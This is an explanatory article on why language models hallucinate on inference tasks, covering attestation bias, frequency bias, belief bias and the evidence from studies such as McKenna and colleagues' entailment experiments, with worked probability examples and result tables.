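# Attestation bias, frequency bias and plausibility as sources of hallucination in language models

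## Truth, plausibility and familiarity in language models

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which words follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to summarise documents, answer questions from those documents and check claims against them. A characteristic mistake in these tasks is to answer that a text supports a claim it never makes, because the claim is well known from elsewhere.

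*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another. One item asks whether "George Bush resided in Texas" implies that George Bush is a politician from Texas. It does not, because a person can live in Texas without being a politician, but the conclusion is true and often repeated. On items where the conclusion did not follow, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM wrongly answered yes about twice as often when they also classed the conclusion as true on its own as when they did not.

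A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the given text. Definitions vary a little. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods, and they mention a common alternative that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. In tests of inference, the word has a narrower sense, a false claim that one statement follows from another. The Bush answer is therefore a hallucination because it wrongly claims that the text supports the statement, even though George Bush is a politician from Texas.

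### How a model assigns probability to a sentence

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole sentence. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead:

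log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

In an invented example with one token per word, a model scores the sentences "Lions eat meat" and "Lions eat hay". It gives "Lions" a probability of 0.001 as the first word and "eat" a probability of 0.05 after it. It then gives "meat" a probability of 0.2 and "hay" a probability of 0.002. In base-10 logarithms, the sentence about meat scores −3.0 − 1.3 − 0.7 = −5.0, and the sentence about hay scores −3.0 − 1.3 − 2.7 = −7.0. The difference of 2 means that the model rates the first sentence a hundred times as probable. Each further token can only lower the sum, so researchers often divide by the number of tokens before they compare sentences of different lengths.

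The probabilities come from pretraining, the long first stage in which developers fit the model to its corpus. Kalai and colleagues write the standard objective as the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text x. Training aims to make this average, called the loss, as low as possible. Suppose that seven in ten training sentences beginning "If you smash a mirror, you will have" continue with seven years of bad luck, and three in ten continue some other way. A model that gives the superstition a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.27 on this choice (again in base 10). Raising the probability to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.60. Lowering it to 0.1, because smashing a mirror does not cause bad luck, increases the loss to 0.71. The loss is lowest when the probability matches the continuation's share of the training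 text, whether or not the continuation is true.

Kalai and colleagues make this point more generally. If rescaling the probabilities of all strings above some probability threshold would reduce the loss, training has not reached a minimum. A well-trained base model should therefore be roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies in the text. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can make it less calibrated.

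A sentence's probability also mixes together several things that a reader would want to keep apart. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat it as a sum over the messages m that the writer might have had in mind and over whether the wording is grammatical (g = 1) or not (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

A well-calibrated model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because people write about unnamed men more often than about people named Cordelia. A sentence's message can even affect its probability more than its grammar does. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned a lower probability to the correct sentence "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", and Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of result to how rarely people talk about several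 moons. Strange content, clumsy grammar or an uncommon name can each lower a sentence's probability, so the probability alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A statement can be true, treated as true by the model, plausible, or familiar in its wording. These properties usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them a model has relied on.

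*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of common misconceptions, counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. "Libras have friendly personalities" is false by this standard, even if many horoscopes repeat it.

A model is said to believe a statement if it classes the statement as true when asked, which implies nothing about an inner life. Some researchers measure belief by the probability that the model gives to the answer "True". McKenna and colleagues asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown, and used the answer to estimate whether the statement is attested, meaning that it occurs in some form in the training text. Belief and attestation can differ. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may fail to confirm a fact because it is obscure, absent from the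 corpus or in conflict with an outdated record. The paper also counts a claim that the model itself invented as attested, since the model will probably confirm it. Asking the model is therefore a fairly direct measure of belief, but only indirect evidence of what the training text contained.

Plausibility is how likely a statement seems given what the model has learned, whether or not anyone has written it down. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that "a person breathing" is more plausible than "a person dying". The second is still more likely to appear in a corpus, because writers seldom report that people breathe.

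Language models learn something about plausibility. *Event knowledge in large language models*, a 2022 comparison of likely and unlikely event descriptions, found that models distinguish "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher" quite well, though their scores also depended on surface properties of the sentences. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether word associations affect how well 35 base models distinguish impossible sentences from unlikely ones. It compared the impossible sentence "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" with a merely unlikely version ending in "the explorer", which is less closely associated with cars. On pairs of this type, every model favored the impossible sentence at least half the time.

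Familiarity means exposure during training, which can be to a particular wording, a statement in any wording, or an entity such as a person or place. A model may have seen George Bush's name many thousands of times without ever seeing a given sentence about him. Outside researchers mostly cannot search the training corpora, so they estimate familiarity indirectly. McKenna and colleagues used phrase counts from Google's collection of scanned books. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the origin of statements, comparing claims from well-known fiction with synthetic claims that no model is likely to have seen. Neither kind is true of the real world, so the intended difference between them is familiarity.

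The table below compares the four properties. The knuckle and cousin examples come from questions that GPT-3 answered falsely in TruthfulQA. The Spanish word and the pair of numbers come from *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark (2023), who chose simple statements that their models were very likely to handle correctly. The plausibility and wording columns are rough judgments, not corpus counts.

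| Statement | True? | Plausible? | Wording | Believed by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google owns YouTube. | Yes | Yes | Frequent | Very likely |
| Cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. (common misconception) | No | Yes | Frequent | Yes: GPT-3 asserted it |
| First cousins may marry in California. (surprising truth) | Yes | Less than its opposite | Rare | No: GPT-3 asserted the opposite |
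| The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | Yes | Yes | Rare | Very likely |
| Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | No | No | Rare | Very likely not |

### Why familiarity is usually a good guide, and when it fails

Most of what people write about the location of cities or the meaning of words is correct, so a model that learns what people write also learns a good deal about what is true. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and the log probability that Meta's LLaMA-2-70B gave them. For translations of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95.

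Adding the word "not" turned the correlations negative, −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France a higher probability than any other country. The familiar association between Paris and France survives the negation, so the most probable country makes the sentence false.

On a wider range of statements, probability starts out as a weaker guide to truth. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, scored 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They measured the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scoring each sentence by its log probability gave 0.73 in English but only 0.55 in Hindi. Asking the model whether a statement was true and using the probability of "True" gave 0.62 in English, while comparing the probabilities of "True"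 and "False" gave 0.74. They did slightly better (0.78) by computing the probability of the same claim twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones, and taking the difference. They reason that word frequency and surface form affect both probabilities, so subtracting one from the other should partly cancel those effects. The improvement over raw probability is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

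Popular falsehoods are a harder case because the training text itself repeats them. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. In 2021, the best model they tested answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless answer about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in model output, so the results from these older models are mainly evidence of what models learn from prediction alone.

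Errors also arise from too little exposure. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model cannot infer from patterns in its training data. They proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate such facts at a rate close to the share that occurs exactly once in that data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus occur once, a base model should get at least about a fifth wrong. Their analysis gives no such reason for errors on facts that occur more often. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates. Each date was plausible and in a familiar format, but the statement that it was Kalai's birthday can hardly have been familiar. The Bush error has nearly the opposite cause, because that claim appeared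 too often in the training data.

### The inference task

Sometimes a model's answer should depend on what a particular text says, not on what is generally true. McKenna and colleagues describe a company that gives a model its staff rulebook and lets employees ask questions. An employee wants to know what this rulebook provides, so an answer the model learned from other companies' rules is wrong even if it describes most workplaces correctly.

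Researchers use the inference task to study a simple version of this situation. The model receives two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and must judge whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. Because both items have the same hypothesis, a model that uses only the hypothesis will give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

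Entailment does not require a true hypothesis either. Liu and colleagues give the example "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay". The inference is sound, but the conclusion contradicts what is written about lions. A model that relies on its training text would be expected to reject this entailment and accept the Bush item with the wrong premise. Attestation bias is this tendency to affirm an entailment because the hypothesis is attested. Relative frequency bias is a separate tendency to affirm an entailment when the premise's predicate is less common than the hypothesis's.

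### Methods for looking inside a model

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answer alone whether truth, plausibility or familiarity produced it. They therefore also examine activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that later steps of the computation may never use it. The probe may also have learned to detect a property that correlates with truth instead of truth itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses supposed truth probes that failed on negated sentences.

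A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. One way to find such a direction is to average the differences between activations on contrasting sentences, as *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) does with probable and impossible events. If adding the vector changes the model's answers, that is causal evidence, which probe accuracy cannot provide.

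A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct each activation from a few components chosen from a very large set. Each component is called a latent. As *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) explains, the hope is that individual latents match concepts people can interpret.

### Two questions

A well-known true sentence has familiar wording and common words, and the model labels it true, so any of these three properties could explain a wrong "yes" on the Bush item. Only tests that separate them, for instance with rare truths or familiar fictions, can show which one causes the errors.

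The other question is whether entity recognition already explains the errors. Entity recognition is an internal signal that separates entities the model can recall facts about from those it cannot. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) credits Ferrando and colleagues with using sparse autoencoders to find directions that carry this signal. The signal is naturally relevant to the invented birthday, where the model should have declined to answer. It is less obviously relevant to the Bush item, because both versions name the same man and the same state. Recognising George Bush might make a yes more likely in general, but it does not indicate which of the two premises supports the conclusion.

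## 2018 to 2022: Early evidence that content sways judgments of inference

Several years before McKenna and colleagues named attestation bias, researchers knew that a system could do well on inference tests without using the premise. They also knew from psychology that people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, and by 2022 they had found a similar effect in language models. The models in these early experiments are now obsolete. Later models are much better at logic and arithmetic, but between 2024 and 2026 researchers still found that belief affected their judgments.

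### Passing an inference test without the premise

Most large inference datasets of the 2010s used three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Neutral means that the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis. If the labels are evenly balanced, a system that always gives the most common label gets about a third of the items right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, proposed a stronger baseline. They trained a standard neural inference model to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. If a dataset requires comparing the two sentences, this hypothesis-only baseline should do no better than always giving the most common label.

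On SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, the baseline, which read only the hypothesis, got 69 percent of the test items right, compared with 34 percent for the constant guess. On MultiNLI, which takes its premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, it got 56 percent, compared with 35. The best system of the time read both sentences and scored 89 percent on SNLI, so the baseline achieved nearly two-thirds of that system's lead over the constant guess without reading the premise. The baseline beat the constant guess on six of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tried.

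The way people wrote SNLI explains much of this. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Poliak and colleagues looked for words that give the label away by computing, for each word w and label l, the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". Captions mostly describe people doing things, and the easiest way to contradict one is to write that the people are asleep or that nobody is there.

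Other datasets contained other clues. In FrameNet Plus, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. Among sampled hypotheses that the baseline labelled correctly, 88 percent of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those not entailed. In a dataset about the participants in events, the baseline labelled "Experts were sentient" as entailed and "The campaign was sentient" as not entailed. Poliak and colleagues treat this last case differently because it is real knowledge about experts and campaigns, but it still lets a system answer without reading the premise.

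These scores reveal flaws in the datasets as much as in the models. The classifier learned to predict labels, and words such as "Nobody" do predict them, including in a test set written by the same crowd workers. On MPE, a dataset without such strong give-away words, the baseline did no better than always guessing the same label. A high baseline score shows that a system given both sentences could ignore the premise and still score well, but not that it does so. The method is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only version of ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, as part of an attempt to reduce reliance on these clues.

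The classifier learned its give-away words from thousands of labelled examples, so that training can't explain why a language model without it would get the Bush item wrong. One possible explanation is that the model judges the argument by whether its conclusion is believable, a tendency psychologists had already studied in people.

### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises about three categories. In one, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Almost everyone would agree with the conclusion, but it does not follow, because the premises could still be true if the only addictive things were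 expensive cigarettes.

The experimenters exchanged the categories to make valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. A separate group rated the conclusions to check that they differed in believability. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument as valid.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
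|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, students accepted 46 percent of the valid arguments and 8 percent of the invalid ones. The pattern was much the same in the second experiment, whether students read the argument inside a short news-like passage or saw the premises by themselves.

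Students might have misunderstood the task, so the instructions in the third experiment stressed that the conclusion had to follow from "this information only". Students were right 97 percent of the time when belief and logic agreed, but only 43 percent when the two conflicted. In the second experiment, which had weaker instructions, they were right in 48 percent of the conflicting cases, so the stronger wording brought no visible improvement.

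Many of the students also explained their reasoning aloud. In the first two experiments, those who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion brought in irrelevant information less often than those who rejected it. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. The acceptance rates fit both this explanation and another they consider, that students did not fully understand that a conclusion can be consistent with the premises without following from them.

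### The same kinds of problem given to language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) tested for these effects in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Content effects, such as belief bias, occur when the subject matter of a reasoning problem changes the answers although its logical form stays the same. A revised version, later published in *PNAS Nexus*, added Google's PaLM 2 models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and nearly a thousand human participants.

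The researchers used three tasks and varied the content of each while keeping its logical form. In the first task, a simple inference, a model read "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" and had to choose between "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". In a second version of this task, the premise made puddles larger than seas, so the correct ending contradicted common knowledge. A third version replaced the nouns with invented words such as "vuffs" and "feps". Common knowledge doesn't cover invented words, so a model that does well on this version must be using the form of the sentence.

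The size of the effect on this task depended heavily on the setup. In 2022 Chinchilla was given only the unfinished sentence, and it scored above chance only when the correct ending agreed with common knowledge. The revised version added a short instruction and both endings to the prompt, and the models answered almost perfectly. Across five models, accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower on unbelievable endings than on believable ones, after adjustment for human performance on the same items. That difference was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers removed the instruction, Chinchilla again did much worse on the unbelievable endings.

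Syllogisms produced a larger and more stable effect. The researchers wrote twelve sets of four arguments, one for each combination of validity and believability. In 2022, Chinchilla called most arguments with believable conclusions valid and most with unbelievable conclusions invalid, whatever their logic. It also called most arguments with invented words valid. This suggests that "valid" was close to its default answer, and that content mainly made it reject arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Attestation bias has the opposite effect, since a known conclusion makes the model answer yes.

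In the revised version, GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted several invalid ones. Chinchilla and a smaller PaLM 2 model still judged arguments mainly by their content. Additional training to follow instructions made no consistent difference. Five solved examples in the prompt weakened Chinchilla's content effect only slightly.

A model may also be more likely to answer "valid" regardless of the question. To correct for this, the researchers measured how much adding the question to the instructions raised the probability of each answer. Without the correction, several models answered "valid" for every argument. The models that varied their answers still favored believable conclusions, so the correction is unlikely to have created the effect.

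The third task was the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side must have a 3 on the other. The right choices are D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The language models also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, such as a rule linking plural words to positive emotions. However, the PaLM 2 models sometimes did about as well on rules with invented words as on realistic ones.

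These experiments show that content matters, but not which property of the content is responsible. For the simple inferences, an earlier DeepMind model generated comparisons such as "puddles are smaller than seas", and the researchers removed the false and subjective ones. The remaining statements were true, plausible and probably worded in ways to which language models assign high probability. The results were similar when the 2022 version replaced believability with the probability that the model assigned to the hypothesis on its own. Either a stored belief about puddles or a preference for probable wording would produce this pattern.

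Dasgupta and colleagues offer two possible explanations for such effects. Models may copy the reasoning errors in human writing. Alternatively, favoring believable statements may help a model predict the next word, since most text describes believable situations. Deciding between these explanations would require training models on different data, which the researchers suggest as future work.

### Frequency in the training text

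On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, truthfulness fell as model size increased, which points more directly to the training text as the source of false answers. Larger models do better on most language tasks, but Lin and colleagues expected the reverse here if models learn false answers from their training text, because a larger model learns that text more thoroughly, including its misconceptions. They therefore considered further training with a different objective more promising than increasing size alone. However, comparing model sizes does not show how often any particular misconception appeared in the training text.

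Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often terms occurred in the Pile, a large, searchable text collection, and tested GPT-style models trained on it. The tasks included arithmetic and unit conversion, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Models were consistently more accurate on problems whose terms, such as numbers, were more common in the Pile. In some cases, their accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of terms than on the least frequent tenth.

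If a model had learned a general method of multiplication, its accuracy should not depend this much on which numbers it receives. But the result is a correlation, and common numbers are often small or round, which may itself make some problems easier. The result also concerns familiarity with individual terms, whereas the Bush item involves a familiar statement. Relative frequency bias differs from both because it depends on which of two predicates in the same item is more common. Razeghi and colleagues show that rare terms go with more errors, but their finding doesn't predict whether a model will wrongly accept or wrongly reject an inference.

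### Whether using background knowledge is a mistake

Belief bias counts as an error only if inferences should be judged by logical validity, a standard the philosopher David Thorstad questions in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. He argues that because the world is uncertain, people usually have good reason to ask how likely a conclusion is given everything they know. By that standard, they should more readily accept a conclusion they already had grounds to believe. Thorstad does not defend every alleged bias. He accepts that some models show framing effects, where rewording the same choice changes the answer, and he considers these undesirable.

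In one of his examples, "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety can fly" implies "if Tweety is a bird and one second old, Tweety can fly" on a common reading of "if" in logic. Most people reject this inference, and they are right to, because the first sentence is only a claim about what is likely.

Thorstad makes a similar argument about the Wason task, using work by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. Suppose the person turning the cards wants to learn whether Ds and 3s tend to go together, and both are rare. The most informative cards are then D and 3, the supposedly mistaken choice many people make. Chinchilla, which chose the logically correct pair at most about half the time in 2022, also had a significant tendency to turn the card that corresponds to the 3. He concludes that anyone who excuses people on these grounds should excuse the model too.

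The answer to the Bush item depends on the standard of inference. Let h be the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas and p the premise that he lived there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives h a probability of 0.98 both before and after reading p. If the question is whether h is likely given p and everything else the model has learned, the answer is yes, since P(h | p) is high. If the question is whether p guarantees h, the answer is no. Poliak and colleagues also mention an intermediate standard from 2005, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if and only if it makes the hypothesis more probable, so that P(h | p) > P(h). The answer is no under that standard too, because p did not raise the probability of h.

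When a model is instructed to judge only from the premise, the prior probability of the conclusion has no bearing on the correct answer. A model that relies on it makes a mistake, even if the same habit works well elsewhere. Evans and colleagues gave such an instruction in their third experiment, and Dasgupta and colleagues told the models to assume that the premises of each syllogism were true and decide whether the conclusion followed. Belief affected the answers in both studies. Thorstad's argument may explain why people and models develop this habit, but it does not make these answers correct.

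His defence is stronger where the instructions were vague. For the Wason task, the instructions in the revised version were only to answer carefully. For the simple inferences in 2022, Chinchilla received an unfinished sentence, and its training had rewarded, roughly, continuing text in a believable way.

Thorstad adds that Chinchilla could learn the logical reading quickly, citing its improvement after what he calls five rounds of pretraining. But Dasgupta and colleagues did not train the model further; they put five solved examples in the prompt. On simple inferences, a few examples brought Chinchilla close to perfect accuracy, so it may well have misread the task at first. That explanation is less convincing for syllogisms, where most of the content effect remained even with a clear instruction and five solved examples.

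## 2023: Attestation bias and relative frequency bias

Dasgupta and colleagues showed that content changes a model's judgments, but their results could not show whether the cause was a stored belief or the general statistics of the training text. In December 2023, McKenna and colleagues published a study in which they tried to measure the two separately. They altered inference items one part at a time and counted how often models wrongly answered that the premise entailed the hypothesis. They attributed many of these errors to attestation bias and, when the models had no relevant facts to draw on, to relative frequency bias.

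The models were Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (version text-davinci-003) and Google's PaLM-540B. Developers have since replaced all three, so the percentages below describe old models.

### The inference items

The items come from the Levy/Holt dataset. Levy and Dagan (2016), in *Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering*, built its first version by turning inference into simple factual questions, which let them collect about 16,000 examples. The two statements in each pair concern the same two entities and differ only in the predicate, the words that express the relation between them. Holt (2019), in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, later had annotators judge each pair in both directions, because some of the original labels did not reflect the direction of the inference.

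McKenna and colleagues used the 1,784 test items in which the inference holds in only one direction, half of them in the valid direction and half in the invalid one. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but the reverse fails because India might export very little. A model that detected only that two statements were on the same topic would give the same answer in both directions and get half of the items right.

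Training a model on this dataset would have caused a problem, because the hypotheses alone contain strong clues to the labels. Li, Hosseini and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on such one-directional items. It scored 82.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but a version that saw the word "true" in place of every premise still scored 48.9. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (2022), which used the same 1,784 items, gives a similar warning about fine-tuning. McKenna and colleagues did no training and showed each model only a few solved examples in the prompt.

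### The prompt and a possible misreading

Each prompt began with four solved examples, each with a short explanation. Two showed that "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube" but not the reverse, since a company can own something without having bought it. The other two made the same point about driving to the mall and going to the mall. The model then had to classify a new item as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the researchers counted both neutral and contradiction as a no. Without the solved examples, LLaMA performed close to chance, and GPT-3.5 did clearly worse than with them.

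The researchers tried several phrasings of the items and kept the one that worked best on a separate development set. For the tests with random premises, this was "If [premise], then [hypothesis]".

One of the solved examples in the prompt shows that a true and famous hypothesis need not follow from its premise. Google did buy YouTube, but the prompt gives "neutral" as the correct answer to "If Google owns YouTube, then Google bought YouTube". The example therefore rules out reading the if-then sentences as in elementary logic, where such a sentence is true whenever its second half is true. That reading would otherwise have been a reasonable basis for answering yes to "If George Bush resided in Texas, then George Bush is a politician from Texas".

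### How the study measured each bias

To estimate whether a hypothesis was attested, the researchers showed it to the model without its premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. This prompt also contained solved examples: "Google bought YouTube" was true, "Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees" was unknown, and "The sun rises from the west" was false. A hypothesis counted as attested for a model if that model answered "true". The researchers pooled "false" and "unknown" as not attested. They then calculated the ratio

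P(yes | hypothesis classed as true) / P(yes | hypothesis not classed as true)

where "yes" means that the model judged the premise to entail the hypothesis. If the model's opinion of the hypothesis made no difference, the ratio would be 1.

To measure frequency, the researchers averaged Google's phrase counts from scanned books, known as Google N-grams, over the years 1950 to 2019. They reduced each predicate to its dictionary form, dropped the surrounding words and applied this rule:

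- If the hypothesis's predicate is at least five times as frequent as the premise's, the rule predicts yes.
- If it is at least five times less frequent, the rule predicts no.
- They left out items with a smaller difference.

The rule doesn't depend on meaning, but it often gives the right answer. Sprinting entails running, for example, and people write about running more often because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. According to an early draft of the paper, the rule agreed with the correct label on 1,134 of the 1,432 original items it could decide, or 79 percent. Answering yes to every attested hypothesis and no to the others would have been right on only 53 to 56 percent of all items, depending on the model. A model could therefore gain much more accuracy on this dataset by following frequency than by following attestation, which would barely help.

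### One item in six versions

The table shows how each change alters the rice item. The sentences in the random-premise rows are invented to match the method. The others are the paper's examples, rewritten in the if-then form.

| Version | Item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice. | Yes |
| Random premise | If India imports rice, then India exports rice. | No |
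| Generic labels | If location X exports tons of food Y, then location X exports food Y. | Yes |
| Rare entities | If Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies, then Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies. | Yes |
| Frequent entities | If Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith, then Helsinki exports Granny Smith. | Yes |
| Random premise and generic labels | If location X imports food Y, then location X exports food Y. | No |

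Each random premise had a new predicate that broke its connection with the hypothesis, which stayed the same. To keep the sentence natural, the new predicate had to fit the same types of entity as the original. For example, a predicate relating a medicine to a disease could only replace another predicate that did so.

The generic labels remove the names but keep the types. For the rare and frequent entities, the researchers used real names from the 5 percent that appear least often and the 5 percent that appear most often in a large news collection. They again matched the types, partly because a predicate's meaning can change with its object, as in "running a company" and "running software". Changing the names doesn't affect the correct answer, because the predicates alone determine whether the inference is valid.

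### False entailments when the hypothesis is attested

With random premises, a model that used only the text should always answer no. All three models answered yes to roughly two in five attested hypotheses and to one in five of the rest.

| How often the model answered yes | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original premise, attested hypothesis | 63.6% | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Original premise, other hypothesis | 37.1% | 63.6% | 41.2% |
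| Random premise, attested hypothesis | 39.7% | 41.3% | 39.9% |
| Random premise, other hypothesis | 20.7% | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Ratio for random premises | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The figures for the original premises are hard to interpret because a hypothesis that follows from a true premise is itself true, so even a model that reasoned perfectly might answer yes more often to attested hypotheses. The random premises remove this difficulty because the correct answer no longer varies.

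McKenna and colleagues inspected the random premises and found that 9.6 percent did entail the hypothesis by accident. In those cases a yes is correct, but the analysis counts it as an error. If the accidental entailments were spread evenly across attested and other hypotheses, they would raise both error rates by about the same amount and make the ratio between them look smaller than it is. They may well be spread unevenly, though, because a broad claim is both more likely to be true and easier to entail by accident.

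In an extreme case for GPT-3.5, half of the hypotheses would be attested, all the accidental entailments would be among them, and the model would accept all of these entailments. Then 19.2 of every 100 attested items would be valid, leaving 22.1 errors on the other 80.8, or 27 percent. That is still well above the 18.8 percent for other hypotheses, although the ratio falls from 2.2 to about 1.5. The accidental entailments make the exact doubling uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for the whole effect.

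The comparison is also limited because it uses different hypotheses. Those that a model classes as true may share other features, such as broad predicates, that lead it to answer yes. Changing the names while keeping the predicates better tests whether knowledge about particular entities matters.

### Names as a route to stored facts

The next table gives recall, the share of valid inferences that a model accepted. Changing the names does not affect whether an inference is valid, so recall should stay the same.

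| Recall | Original names | Generic labels | Rare entities | Frequent entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4% | 66.9% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2% | 50.8% | 58.7% | 52.4% |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that the models use names to look up memorized information. "India" and "rice" together retrieve a stored fact that supports answering yes, while "Sloterdijk" and "oatmeal cookies" retrieve nothing. The names are irrelevant to the inference, so a model that reasoned from the predicates would not need them.

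Recall covers only the valid items, however. GPT-3.5's precision, the share of its yes answers that were correct, rose slightly, from 62.4 percent with the original names to 68.8 percent with frequent ones. Because exactly half of the items are valid, precision P and recall R also determine the share of invalid inferences that the model accepted:

false acceptances = R × (1 − P) / P

For GPT-3.5, this share falls from 56 percent with the original names to 25 percent with frequent ones, so its overall accuracy drops only from about 68 to 65 percent. The same calculation gives drops of about 4 points for LLaMA and 8 for PaLM. Much of the change in recall occurs because the models answer yes less often, whether or not yes is correct. This supports the claim that the original names were producing yes answers, including wrong ones. It gives weaker support to the paper's further claim that models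 get worse at drawing inferences about an entity the more text about it they were trained on.

Attestation is unlikely to explain the difference between rare and frequent entities, since the models have probably never seen text about exports of cookies from Sloterdijk or of apples from Helsinki. McKenna and colleagues favor the explanation that extensive exposure to an entity interferes with new inferences about it. Another possibility is that the models have learned enough about Helsinki to treat the claim as implausible, but too little about Sloterdijk to treat its claim as either plausible or implausible. In that case implausibility would be pushing the answer towards no, much as it did when Chinchilla rejected arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

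The attestation ratios don't distinguish between these explanations, because they combine statements that a model considers false with statements it knows nothing about. Separate "false" and "unknown" answers for the sentences about Helsinki and Sloterdijk would be more informative.

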